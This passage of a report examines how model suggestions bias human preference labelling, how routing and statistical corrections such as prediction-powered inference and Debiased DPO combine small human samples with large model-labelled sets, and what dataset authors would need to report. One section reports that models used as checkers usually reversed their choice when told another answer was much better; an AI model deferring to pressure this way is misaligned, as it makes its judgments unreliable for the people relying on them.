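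Participants caught 82% of misspelt figures but only 31% of errors that required them to understand the reporting rules. In one table, the suggestion was correct but looked wrong to anyone who didn't know those rules, and only 21% of participants judged it correctly. Overall accuracy was also low for a task with clear answers, since someone who rejected all seven suggestions would have scored 57%. Nobody did the task without suggestions, so the experiment can't show how many of the mistakes the suggestions caused.

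### Labels with no correct answer to find

A participant can check a doubtful emissions figure against the table, but someone who doubts that answer A is better than answer B may have only their own taste to go on, and the model's suggestion may already have influenced that taste. If the labels are meant to record what people prefer, the correct label is the choice they would have made without seeing the suggestion. A checker persuaded by the suggestion then gives a wrong label without making any mistake they could notice.

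Many preferences seem weak enough for this to happen. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged the same 75 pairs of answers twice, three days apart, and preferred the same answer 68% of the time. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026), Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues argue that annotators often construct a preference on the spot from whatever cues they have.

*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) tested whether people notice when someone changes their choice. Fifty crowd workers each chose between two answers 20 times, then explained some of their choices. In four cases per person, the page presented the answer they had rejected as the one they had chosen. The workers failed to point out the swap 91% of the time, and many praised the answer they had rejected. The swap was harder to notice than a wrong suggestion in pre-labelling, because people could no longer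 see both answers. They also believed the choice was their own, so the result doesn't show how far they would defer to a model.

Models did better at this, but often changed their choices when pressed. When Wu calmly told 15 models that they had chosen the other answer, nine accepted the claim at most 1.5% of the time. When Wu instead called the other answer much better and asked them to reconsider, the typical model changed its choice 91% of the time. So a second model used as a checker may also defer to a suggestion, depending on how the prompt presents it.

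The closest evidence on pre-labelling for subjective tasks is *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025). Crowd workers read 200 quotes from conversations in New York about health and vaccination, and marked which of 20 themes each one contained. Five people read each quote, and a theme counted if at least three chose it. Without suggestions, these majorities chose 40% of the themes that GPT-4 had assigned. When people saw GPT-4's themes first, the figure rose to between 81% and 87%, depending on how the screen displayed them. The number of quotes marked with the theme "basing decisions on data" rose from four to 19. People who saw suggestions felt more confident, but they didn't work faster.

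The suggestions also made GPT-4 look much more accurate. Its F1 score, which combines the share of its labels that were right with the share of the right labels it found, was 0.47 out of 1 when measured against the labels of people who had worked alone. The same output scored 0.79 against the labels of people who had seen its suggestions. Some of that rise could come from better human labels, if its suggestions included themes that people would otherwise have overlooked. But a developer who tests a model against labels that people made by reviewing its output will overestimate how well the model matches people's independent judgment.

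People can also adopt a model's bias. The University of Washington (2025) reports that participants in a hiring experiment showed little bias until they saw a biased model's recommendations.

### Sending people only the doubtful cases

A developer can avoid anchoring people on the model's labels by dividing the items between them and the model. In this approach, called routing, a predictor estimates which items the model is likely to get wrong. People label those items themselves, and the developer keeps the model's labels for the rest.

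Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, tested this at Google DeepMind on 1,918 sentences written by Gemini. A model searched the web for evidence and judged each sentence as accurate or inaccurate 50 times. Its confidence was the share of runs that gave the most common verdict. Sentences with confidence of 62% or less went to people.

| Who judged the sentences | Accuracy |
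|---|---|
| One person | 75.1% |
| Majority of several people | 80.6% |
| Model | 87.7% |
| Model, with people judging the 280 doubtful sentences | 89.3% |
| The same, with people seeing the evidence the model had found | 91.3% |

People were less accurate than the model overall but more accurate on the 280 doubtful sentences, where they were right 71.3% of the time and the model 60.5%. Those sentences were 15% of the total, and the difference on them accounts for the whole gain of 1.6 percentage points. The researchers chose the 62% cut-off using the same sentences, so the gain is probably slightly larger than it would be on new ones.

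The effect also depended on how much of the model's work people saw. People who saw its reasoning and verdict did better than unaided people on sentences it had judged correctly, but worse on those it had got wrong. People who saw only search results and quotations did better on the sentences it had judged correctly and no worse on the others. This benefit disappeared in a later round, after people had gained practice. By then, showing people the full reasoning with verdicts and confidence made them less accurate than letting them work alone.

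For preference pairs, Xu and colleagues use a reward model as the predictor in RLTHF, the method that matched or beat full human labelling with 6% to 7% of the human labels. GPT-4o first labels every pair, and a reward model is trained on those labels. The method then ranks the pairs by how far the reward model scores the response labelled as better above the other one. It keeps the labels at the top and reverses those at the very bottom, where the other response scores much higher. People label the pairs just above the reversed ones. A new reward model is trained on the corrected data, with each human label repeated to give it more weight, and the cycle repeats.

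On a dataset of conversations, GPT-4o's labels matched the human standard 74.7% of the time, and the final reward model matched it 89.6% of the time. On summaries, agreement rose from 78.8% to 88.0%. When people labelled the same number of pairs chosen at random, the gain was about a sixteenth as large on conversations and a fifth as large on summaries.

These accuracies are surprisingly high for ordinary human preferences. Wu's participants judged pairs from the same conversation dataset and agreed with its recorded labels only 56% of the time. The labels used as the standard in the routing test were therefore probably much more consistent than individual people's choices, and routing might help less with noisier labels.

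Like RLTHF, routing by confidence can miss a systematic bias, because a model that favours longer answers may do so in all 50 runs. Sending people a random sample of the confident cases as well would help reveal such a bias.

### How much did human labels add at Skywork?

The Skywork-Reward-V2 project, which uses human "gold" labels to guide models' "silver" ones, offers a more direct comparison. Liu and colleagues started with a reward model trained on a small dataset, then added pairs that people or models had checked and measured the change in its average score on a set of reward-model benchmarks. Checking by models alone raised the score by 0.1 points, which could be chance, while checking by people raised it by 2.3. When the models had similar human-labelled pairs as examples, the score was 0.9 points higher than when they checked without them.

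In a second experiment, Liu and colleagues varied the help that people received.

| What the human annotators had | Average score | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| No new labels (starting point) | 71.0 | – |
| The conversation and the two answers | 71.4 | 0.4 |
| The same, with a model's notes on how to judge the pair | 72.1 | 1.1 |
| The full procedure, with search engines and language models | 74.2 | 3.2 |

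People working without help raised the score by only 0.4 points. That gain isn't clearly different from zero, because each group of labels came from a different set of pairs, and differences between the sets alone could move the score by up to 0.6 points. Most of the advantage of "human" labels in this project came from people who could look up facts, have a language model run code and consult other models.

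The benchmarks also favour this kind of work. Some record which answer people preferred, but others test whether a reward model can recognise correct mathematics, working code or accurate facts. A search engine gives an annotator a clear advantage on facts but much less of one on matters of taste. The experiment also didn't include misleading notes, so it can't show how often annotators would follow a model's bad advice.

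### When the human label comes from a chatbot

Sometimes a model replaces the human annotator without the developer's knowledge. In *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023) asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site for small paid tasks, to summarise research abstracts. They estimated from keystrokes and writing style that 33% to 46% of the workers had used a language model. Chatbots summarise well and people find summarising tedious, so the estimate is weak evidence of how often workers use chatbots to choose between two answers.

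Newer evidence suggests much lower rates across ordinary research tasks. In *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) compared the ChatGPT histories of 408 workers who used it at least weekly with their records on Prolific, a higher-quality recruitment site. Although 68% had used ChatGPT for a study at some point, it contributed to only 1% of the group's 712,930 submissions. Twenty-one workers accounted for 64% of the AI-assisted submissions, and the published figures imply that even they used ChatGPT on only 5% to 6% of their submissions. The true rate could be higher because most of the workers also used other chatbots, or lower because the study excluded people who rarely use ChatGPT.

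Existing safeguards would catch little of this AI use in preference data. Prolific's detector checks only open-ended text, but about half of the assisted submissions involved choices, ratings or exact answers. Researchers approved 99.6% of the assisted submissions, including all 60 that had a payment decision and came from studies whose instructions clearly banned AI.

Fully automated respondents also seem rare on most sites. Gordon, Rothschild and colleagues recruited 5,200 respondents from ten platforms for *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers* (2026). They flagged 11% to 16% of those on Mechanical Turk as automated and at most 1% elsewhere, and the flagged answers looked more like those of old-fashioned bots than of language models. Differences in the quality of human answers between types of platform were several times larger than the effect of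 agents or chatbot help.

Prolific funded that study and employs its lead author. According to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*, Prolific's detector made no mistakes on 249 test surveys, but the political scientist Sean Westwood objects that outsiders can't verify the results because the company hasn't shared it. Robinson reports in *The Bots Have Arrived* that CloudResearch, another panel company, has now detected fully autonomous agents on its platforms.

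When workers use chatbots to label a human reference sample, the model annotator looks less biased than it is. Suppose people prefer the longer answer in 55% of pairs, while the model annotator and the workers' chatbots both choose it in 65%. If chatbots supply 1% of the "human" labels, the model's bias appears to be 9.9 percentage points instead of 10. If they supply 40%, the longer answer is chosen in 59% of pairs in the reference sample, and the bias appears to be only 6 points. A statistical correction based on this sample would leave the other 4 points in place.

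Even if few annotators use chatbots overall, one who does can affect a large share of a small sample. If five people label 100 pairs each and one of them passes every pair to a chatbot, a fifth of the reference labels come from a model. Sehgal and colleagues recommend checking single responses and also vetting workers on their record across many studies, which would help to find such a person before they join the sample.

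## Can a small human sample correct a large set of model labels?

A developer with 100,000 model labels and 400 human ones can use both. If the human labels cover a random sample of the same pairs, the developer can use them to estimate the model's average error and adjust the model's result by that amount. Since the 1970s, survey statisticians have used this method when they have a rough measure for everyone and an accurate one for only a sample.

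### Adding the average gap

Let $\hat Y_i$ be the model's label for pair $i$, with 1 for the longer answer and 0 for the shorter, and let $Y_j$ be the human label for pair $j$. With $N$ model labels and $n$ human ones, the corrected estimate of how often people prefer the longer answer is

$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\hat Y_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}(Y_j - \hat Y_j)$$

The first term is the model's average over all pairs, and the second is the average gap between the human and model labels in the reference sample. Suppose the model picks the longer answer in 65% of all pairs. In the reference sample, people pick it in 54% of pairs and the model in 63%. The gap is −9 percentage points, so the estimate is 56%. The estimate is unbiased however bad the model is, because the second term corrects for the model's average error.

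Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced this method to machine learning in 2023 as prediction-powered inference. *PPI is the Difference Estimator* (Mozer, 2026) shows that the formula is identical to one that Cassel, Särndal and Wretman published for surveys in 1976.

The estimate still has random error, because the gap is estimated from only 400 pairs. The size of that error depends on how closely the human and model labels are correlated. The table describes a model annotator with a bias of 10 points towards the longer answer.

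| Out of 100 pairs | Model picks the longer | Model picks the shorter |
|---|---|---|
| People pick the longer | 50 | 5 |
| People pick the shorter | 15 | 30 |

The correlation between these human and model labels is 0.6. The human labels have a variance of 0.55 × 0.45, or about 0.25. The gaps between the human and model labels are zero in 80 of the 100 pairs and have a variance of 0.19. The typical error is therefore 2.2 points, compared with 2.5 for the human labels alone.

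With a weakly correlated model, the correction can add more noise than it removes. A refined version, called PPI++ in machine learning and the generalised regression estimator in survey research, avoids this by adjusting how much the model's labels count:

$$\hat\theta_\lambda = \bar Y_n + \lambda\big(\bar{\hat Y}_N - \bar{\hat Y}_n\big)$$

The bars mark averages over the $n$ reference pairs or all $N$ pairs. Setting $\lambda$ to 1 gives the first formula, and setting it to 0 ignores the model. The best value here is about 0.63, which gives 54% + 0.63 × (65% − 63%), or 55.3%. The model picked the longer answer less often in the sample than overall, which suggests that the sample has slightly too few pairs in which people would prefer the longer answer. So the formula raises the human figure a little.

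### How much human work can this save?

With the best $\lambda$ and unlimited model labels, $n$ human labels are worth

$$\frac{n}{1-\rho^2}$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation. At 0.6, 400 human labels do the work of 400/0.64, or 625. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, prove that no other unbiased method can do better with two-way labels and a random reference sample, unless it uses more information about each case.

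Most of this gain takes only about 4,000 model labels, which make the 400 human labels worth about 595 human labels. At Lambert's prices, those model labels would cost at most $40, while 195 more human labels would cost at least $195. The saving is worthwhile, but the developer still needs hundreds of human labels unless the correlation is very high. At a correlation of 0.8, 400 human labels are worth about 1,100, and at 0.9 they are worth about 2,100.

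High agreement doesn't guarantee a high correlation. Suppose a chat model answers 90% of questions correctly, and a judge's verdicts on those answers are also right 90% of the time. A judge that approved every answer would be right just as often, but its verdicts would give the developer no information. If the judge's mistakes were split evenly between approving wrong answers and rejecting right ones, 400 human labels combined with its verdicts would give as precise an estimate as about 500 human labels alone. In the best case, where all the judge's mistakes are rejections of right answers, they would match 720.

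Dorner and colleagues prove a general version of this. If the judge's verdicts are right no more often than the answers it is judging, they can at most double the value of the human labels. In their experiments on MMLU and MT-Bench, the gain from binary verdicts stayed below a factor of two except when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. The limit doesn't apply where judging is much easier than answering, and it doesn't automatically apply to preference pairs. If each answer in a pair wins half the time and the model errs equally in both directions, the correlation between model and human labels is twice their agreement rate minus one, so doubling the value of the human labels requires about 85% agreement.

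### Correcting the measured rate of harm

For a yes-or-no label, an older method works backwards from the model's error rates. Sensitivity is the share of unsafe items that the model flags, and specificity is the share of safe items that it leaves alone. Rogan and Gladen published the correction in 1978 for medical screening tests:

$$\text{true rate} = \frac{\text{measured rate} + \text{specificity} - 1}{\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1}$$

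The annotator in the earlier safety example flagged 90% of unsafe items and 5% of safe ones, so it labeled 9.25% of all items unsafe. The correction gives (0.0925 + 0.95 − 1)/(0.90 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.0425/0.85 = 5%, which is the true rate.

When harm is rare, the corrected rate depends heavily on the estimated specificity. If the developer estimated specificity at 0.97 instead of 0.95, the corrected rate would be 7.2%, and at 0.93 it would be 2.7%. A random sample of 400 items contains about 380 safe ones, enough to estimate specificity to within about 1 percentage point. The table shows the typical error of each method in this example, with 10,000 model labels and 400 human ones.

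| Method | Typical error, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 1.1 |
| Rogan-Gladen correction | 1.4 |
| Adding the average gap | 1.2 |
| Adding the gap with the best $\lambda$ | 0.8 |

The Rogan-Gladen correction does worse than using the human sample alone. It uses that sample only to learn the model's error rates and ignores the share of the sample that is unsafe, about 5%. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that adding the average gap always has a lower variance than the Rogan-Gladen correction in large random samples.

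The older Rogan-Gladen correction has an advantage when the share of unsafe items in the reference sample differs from the share in the full data. Suppose half the human-labelled items are unsafe. The model misses 10% of those and wrongly flags 5% of the rest, so it understates the sample's unsafe share by 2.5 points. Adding that gap to the model's 9.25% for the full data gives 11.75%, which is further from the true 5%, while the Rogan-Gladen correction still gives 5%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends the older method for this reason.

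Their argument requires the model's error rates to be the same in both datasets. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which applied the correction to 65,704 pairs, lists this assumption as a limitation. The assumption often fails when developers reuse one set of error rates for several chat models. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) had Mistral Large judge answers to biology questions from two chat models. Gemma 3 was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but the judge's raw verdicts put it 12.7 points behind. A Rogan-Gladen correction with shared error rates put it 33 points behind, with a 95% interval of 19 to 49 points.

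The judge could barely tell Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones. For Gemma, sensitivity plus specificity minus 1 was 0.09, compared with 0.38 for Qwen. The correction divides by this number, so when it is small, any mistake in the error rates has a large effect. PPI++, with a separate reference sample for each chat model, correctly put Gemma ahead but overstated its lead, estimating it at 14.9 points.

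The Rogan-Gladen correction also fails if the judge flags nothing, because the formula can't turn a measured rate of zero into a positive one. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a batch of conversations with transaction agents in which the judge found no defects and human reviewers confirmed 23. Adding the average gap between human and judge labels would at least give the defect rate in a random sample labeled by humans.

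### From correcting a rate to training a model

Correcting an average leaves every label as it was. The developer may know that the longer answer wins 10 points too often, but not which of the 100,000 labels are wrong, and a chat model trains on the individual labels. Xia and colleagues therefore apply the correction to the training loss, which is also an average over pairs. Their method, Debiased DPO, works as follows:

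1. The model annotator labels the large set of pairs, and the developer computes the average DPO loss on those labels.
2. The same annotator labels the pairs that people have already labelled.
3. For each of those pairs, the developer computes the loss with the AI label and with the human label, and takes the difference.
4. The developer subtracts the weighted average of these differences from the loss in step 1.
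5. Training adjusts the chat model to reduce the result, with both parts recomputed as the chat model changes.

In symbols, with $\ell$ for the loss on one pair, $\hat Z$ for an AI label, $Z$ for a human label and $w$ for a weight,

$$L = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ell(\hat Z_i) - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} w_j\big[\ell(\hat Z_j) - \ell(Z_j)\big]$$

When the two labels agree, the bracket is zero. When they disagree, the DPO loss is $-\log\sigma(m)$ with the AI label and $-\log\sigma(-m)$ with the human one, where $m$ is the chat model's current reward for the AI's choice minus its reward for the human's choice. The first loss minus the second is $-m$. Subtracting this difference adds $m$ to the loss, so training can lower the loss by moving the model towards the human's choice. In the example above, the annotator wrongly picked the longer answer in 15 pairs and the shorter one in 5. Three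 quarters of the corrections would therefore favour the shorter answer, which counteracts the length bonus in the AI labels.

One risk is that $m$ can become ever more negative. A flexible model could keep lowering the loss by memorising the few pairs on which the labels disagree. The theory behind the method assumes bounded rewards, which rules this out.

The developer needs the weights because the human-labelled pairs may come from an older dataset, with answers from a different chat model. For each answer, the developer divides its probability under the model that wrote the AI-labelled pairs by its probability under the model that wrote the human-labelled ones. A pair's weight is the product of its two answers' ratios. If one answer is twice as likely under the first model and the other is 1.5 times as likely, the pair counts three times. Xia and colleagues estimated the ratios with a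 classifier trained to tell the two sources apart. Weighting can't help with kinds of answer that never appear in the human-labelled data.

### What the experiments found

Xia and colleagues built a different bias into the AI labels for each of three tasks. The annotator favoured the first answer for film reviews, the longer answer for summaries, and text like its own for conversation. The biased labels matched the target labels on only 63% to 67% of pairs. By default, 20% of the training pairs had target labels. The table shows win rates against the starting model's text for film reviews, and against answers from the original datasets for the other two tasks.

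| Task and final judge | DPO on mixed labels | Debiased DPO | DPO on target labels only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, sentiment model | 83.1% | 86.8% | 89.9% |
| Summaries, Claude Haiku 5.5 | 71.8% | 74.6% | 81.6% |
| Summaries, GPT-6 Luna | 71.9% | 74.1% | 77.2% |
| Conversation, Claude Haiku 5.5 | 57.0% | 59.7% | 64.5% |
| Conversation, GPT-6 Luna | 53.8% | 55.4% | 58.9% |

Debiased DPO closed 29% to 55% of the gap between mixed labels and target labels. The gains on conversation are uncertain because each win rate has a margin of error of 1.9 points, which doesn't include differences between training runs. On summaries, removing the weights lowered the win rate by only about half a point.

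Models replaced people in all of these comparisons. A sentiment model supplied the target labels for film reviews, and Claude Haiku 5.5 supplied them for the other two tasks. Each also judged the results on the tasks it had labeled, although GPT-6 Luna had no part in the training. Human labels are less consistent than Haiku's, so more of the disagreements would be noise if people supplied the labels.

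The human sample also has to be much larger than one used to estimate a rate. In a test with 14,764 summary prompts, target labels on 5% of them (about 740) raised the win rate by 2.4 points with Haiku as the judge, but by only 0.4 with GPT-6 Luna. With target labels on 30% (about 4,400), the gains were 3.8 and 1.9 points, respectively.

### When the reference sample is wrong

All these corrections require a reference sample that represents the rest of the data. Routing breaks this condition because people label only the pairs on which the model seems unsure. Suppose those pairs make up 20% of the data, and the model picks the longer answer more often than people do, by 30 percentage points on those pairs and by 5 on the rest. The overall bias is then 10 points. If the model picks the longer answer in 65% of all pairs, the corrected figure should be 55%, but a developer who used only the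 routed pairs would subtract 30 points and get 35%.

People can still spend more time on doubtful pairs if the developer also samples from the remaining pairs and weights the gap between human and model labels in each group by that group's share of the data. Mozer points out that survey researchers have had rules for this since 1934, which call for sampling more heavily where errors vary most.

A single correction can also hide differences in the judge's error between groups. Suppose a judge overrates one chat model by 8 points because it writes long answers, and overrates another by 2. With equal numbers of reference labels for each, the average overrating is 5 points. Subtracting 5 from both scores leaves the first model's lead 6 points too large, however many human labels the developer collects. Mozer's solution corrects each group separately, but each group then needs its own human labels.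 Dividing 400 labels among eight subjects leaves 50 for each, with a typical error of 5 or 6 points even after the best correction.

If the reference sample includes nobody from a group, the correction moves the result towards the views of the people it does include. Reweighting the annotators can't fix this.

A correction can also go out of date. If a company updates the model annotator and its length bias falls from 10 points to 4, the old correction still subtracts 10 points, turning 59% into 49%, which is 6 points too low. The developer can avoid this without new human labels by running the new version on the same reference pairs and on the full dataset.

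Repeating the original work is harder if the company has withdrawn the old version. Cheng and colleagues therefore suggest choosing a backup model with downloadable weights, which stay available. Across nine text-labelling tasks, whenever a closed model did best, the performance of at least one open model was not detectably different statistically. The two models may still make different mistakes, so a developer who switches needs to measure the gap again.

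Finally, the correction treats the human labels as the truth. The crowd workers in the earlier example prefer the longer answer in 60% of pairs, while the public prefers it in 55%. The method therefore moves the model's 65% only to 60%, and reports a margin of error around 60% instead of 55%. If the target were an expert standard that the model already matched on average, the correction would add error.

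Better reference labels reduce this risk. In Cheng and colleagues' tests, experts agreed with one another more than crowd workers did, by 0.1 to 0.4 on the kappa scale, though agreement alone doesn't show that the experts are right. Repeatedly revising the guidelines raised agreement between models and people by 0.1 to 0.5.

### What a dataset's authors would need to report

Once a reference sample exists, most of the information readers need to judge a dataset's labels is easy to publish. The table combines Fiedler's checklist for model judges and Mozer's survey checks with the problems described in earlier sections.

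| What to report | What a reader can check with it |
|---|---|
| The target, and who gave the reference labels under what guidelines | Whether the human standard fits the purpose |
| Whether those people saw the model's labels or used chatbots | Whether the human labels are independent |
| How the authors chose the reference pairs | Whether the gap applies to the rest of the data |
| The annotator's exact version, prompt and settings, and the order of the answers | Whether others can repeat the labelling |
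| Counts of each combination of human and model label, overall and by subject and language | The direction of the errors and the value of a correction |
| How many pairs the authors dropped or the model left unlabelled, and why | Whether the missing cases differ from the rest |
| Results from a second judge and a second wording | How much depends on one setup |
| Any correction, with a margin of error that includes the reference sample | How precise the corrected figure is |

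Fiedler adds that authors should weaken their claims when a judge does poorly on these checks, instead of choosing whichever correction gives the most favourable result.

The counts matter because an agreement figure alone doesn't show the direction of the errors. With the counts for the annotator described above (200, 20, 60 and 120 of the 400 reference pairs), a reader could work out that it picks the longer answer 10 percentage points more often than people do and that its labels correlate with theirs at 0.6. Authors could also publish the reference pairs with both labels, so that others could test for biases the authors hadn't thought of, such as a preference for answers with many citations.
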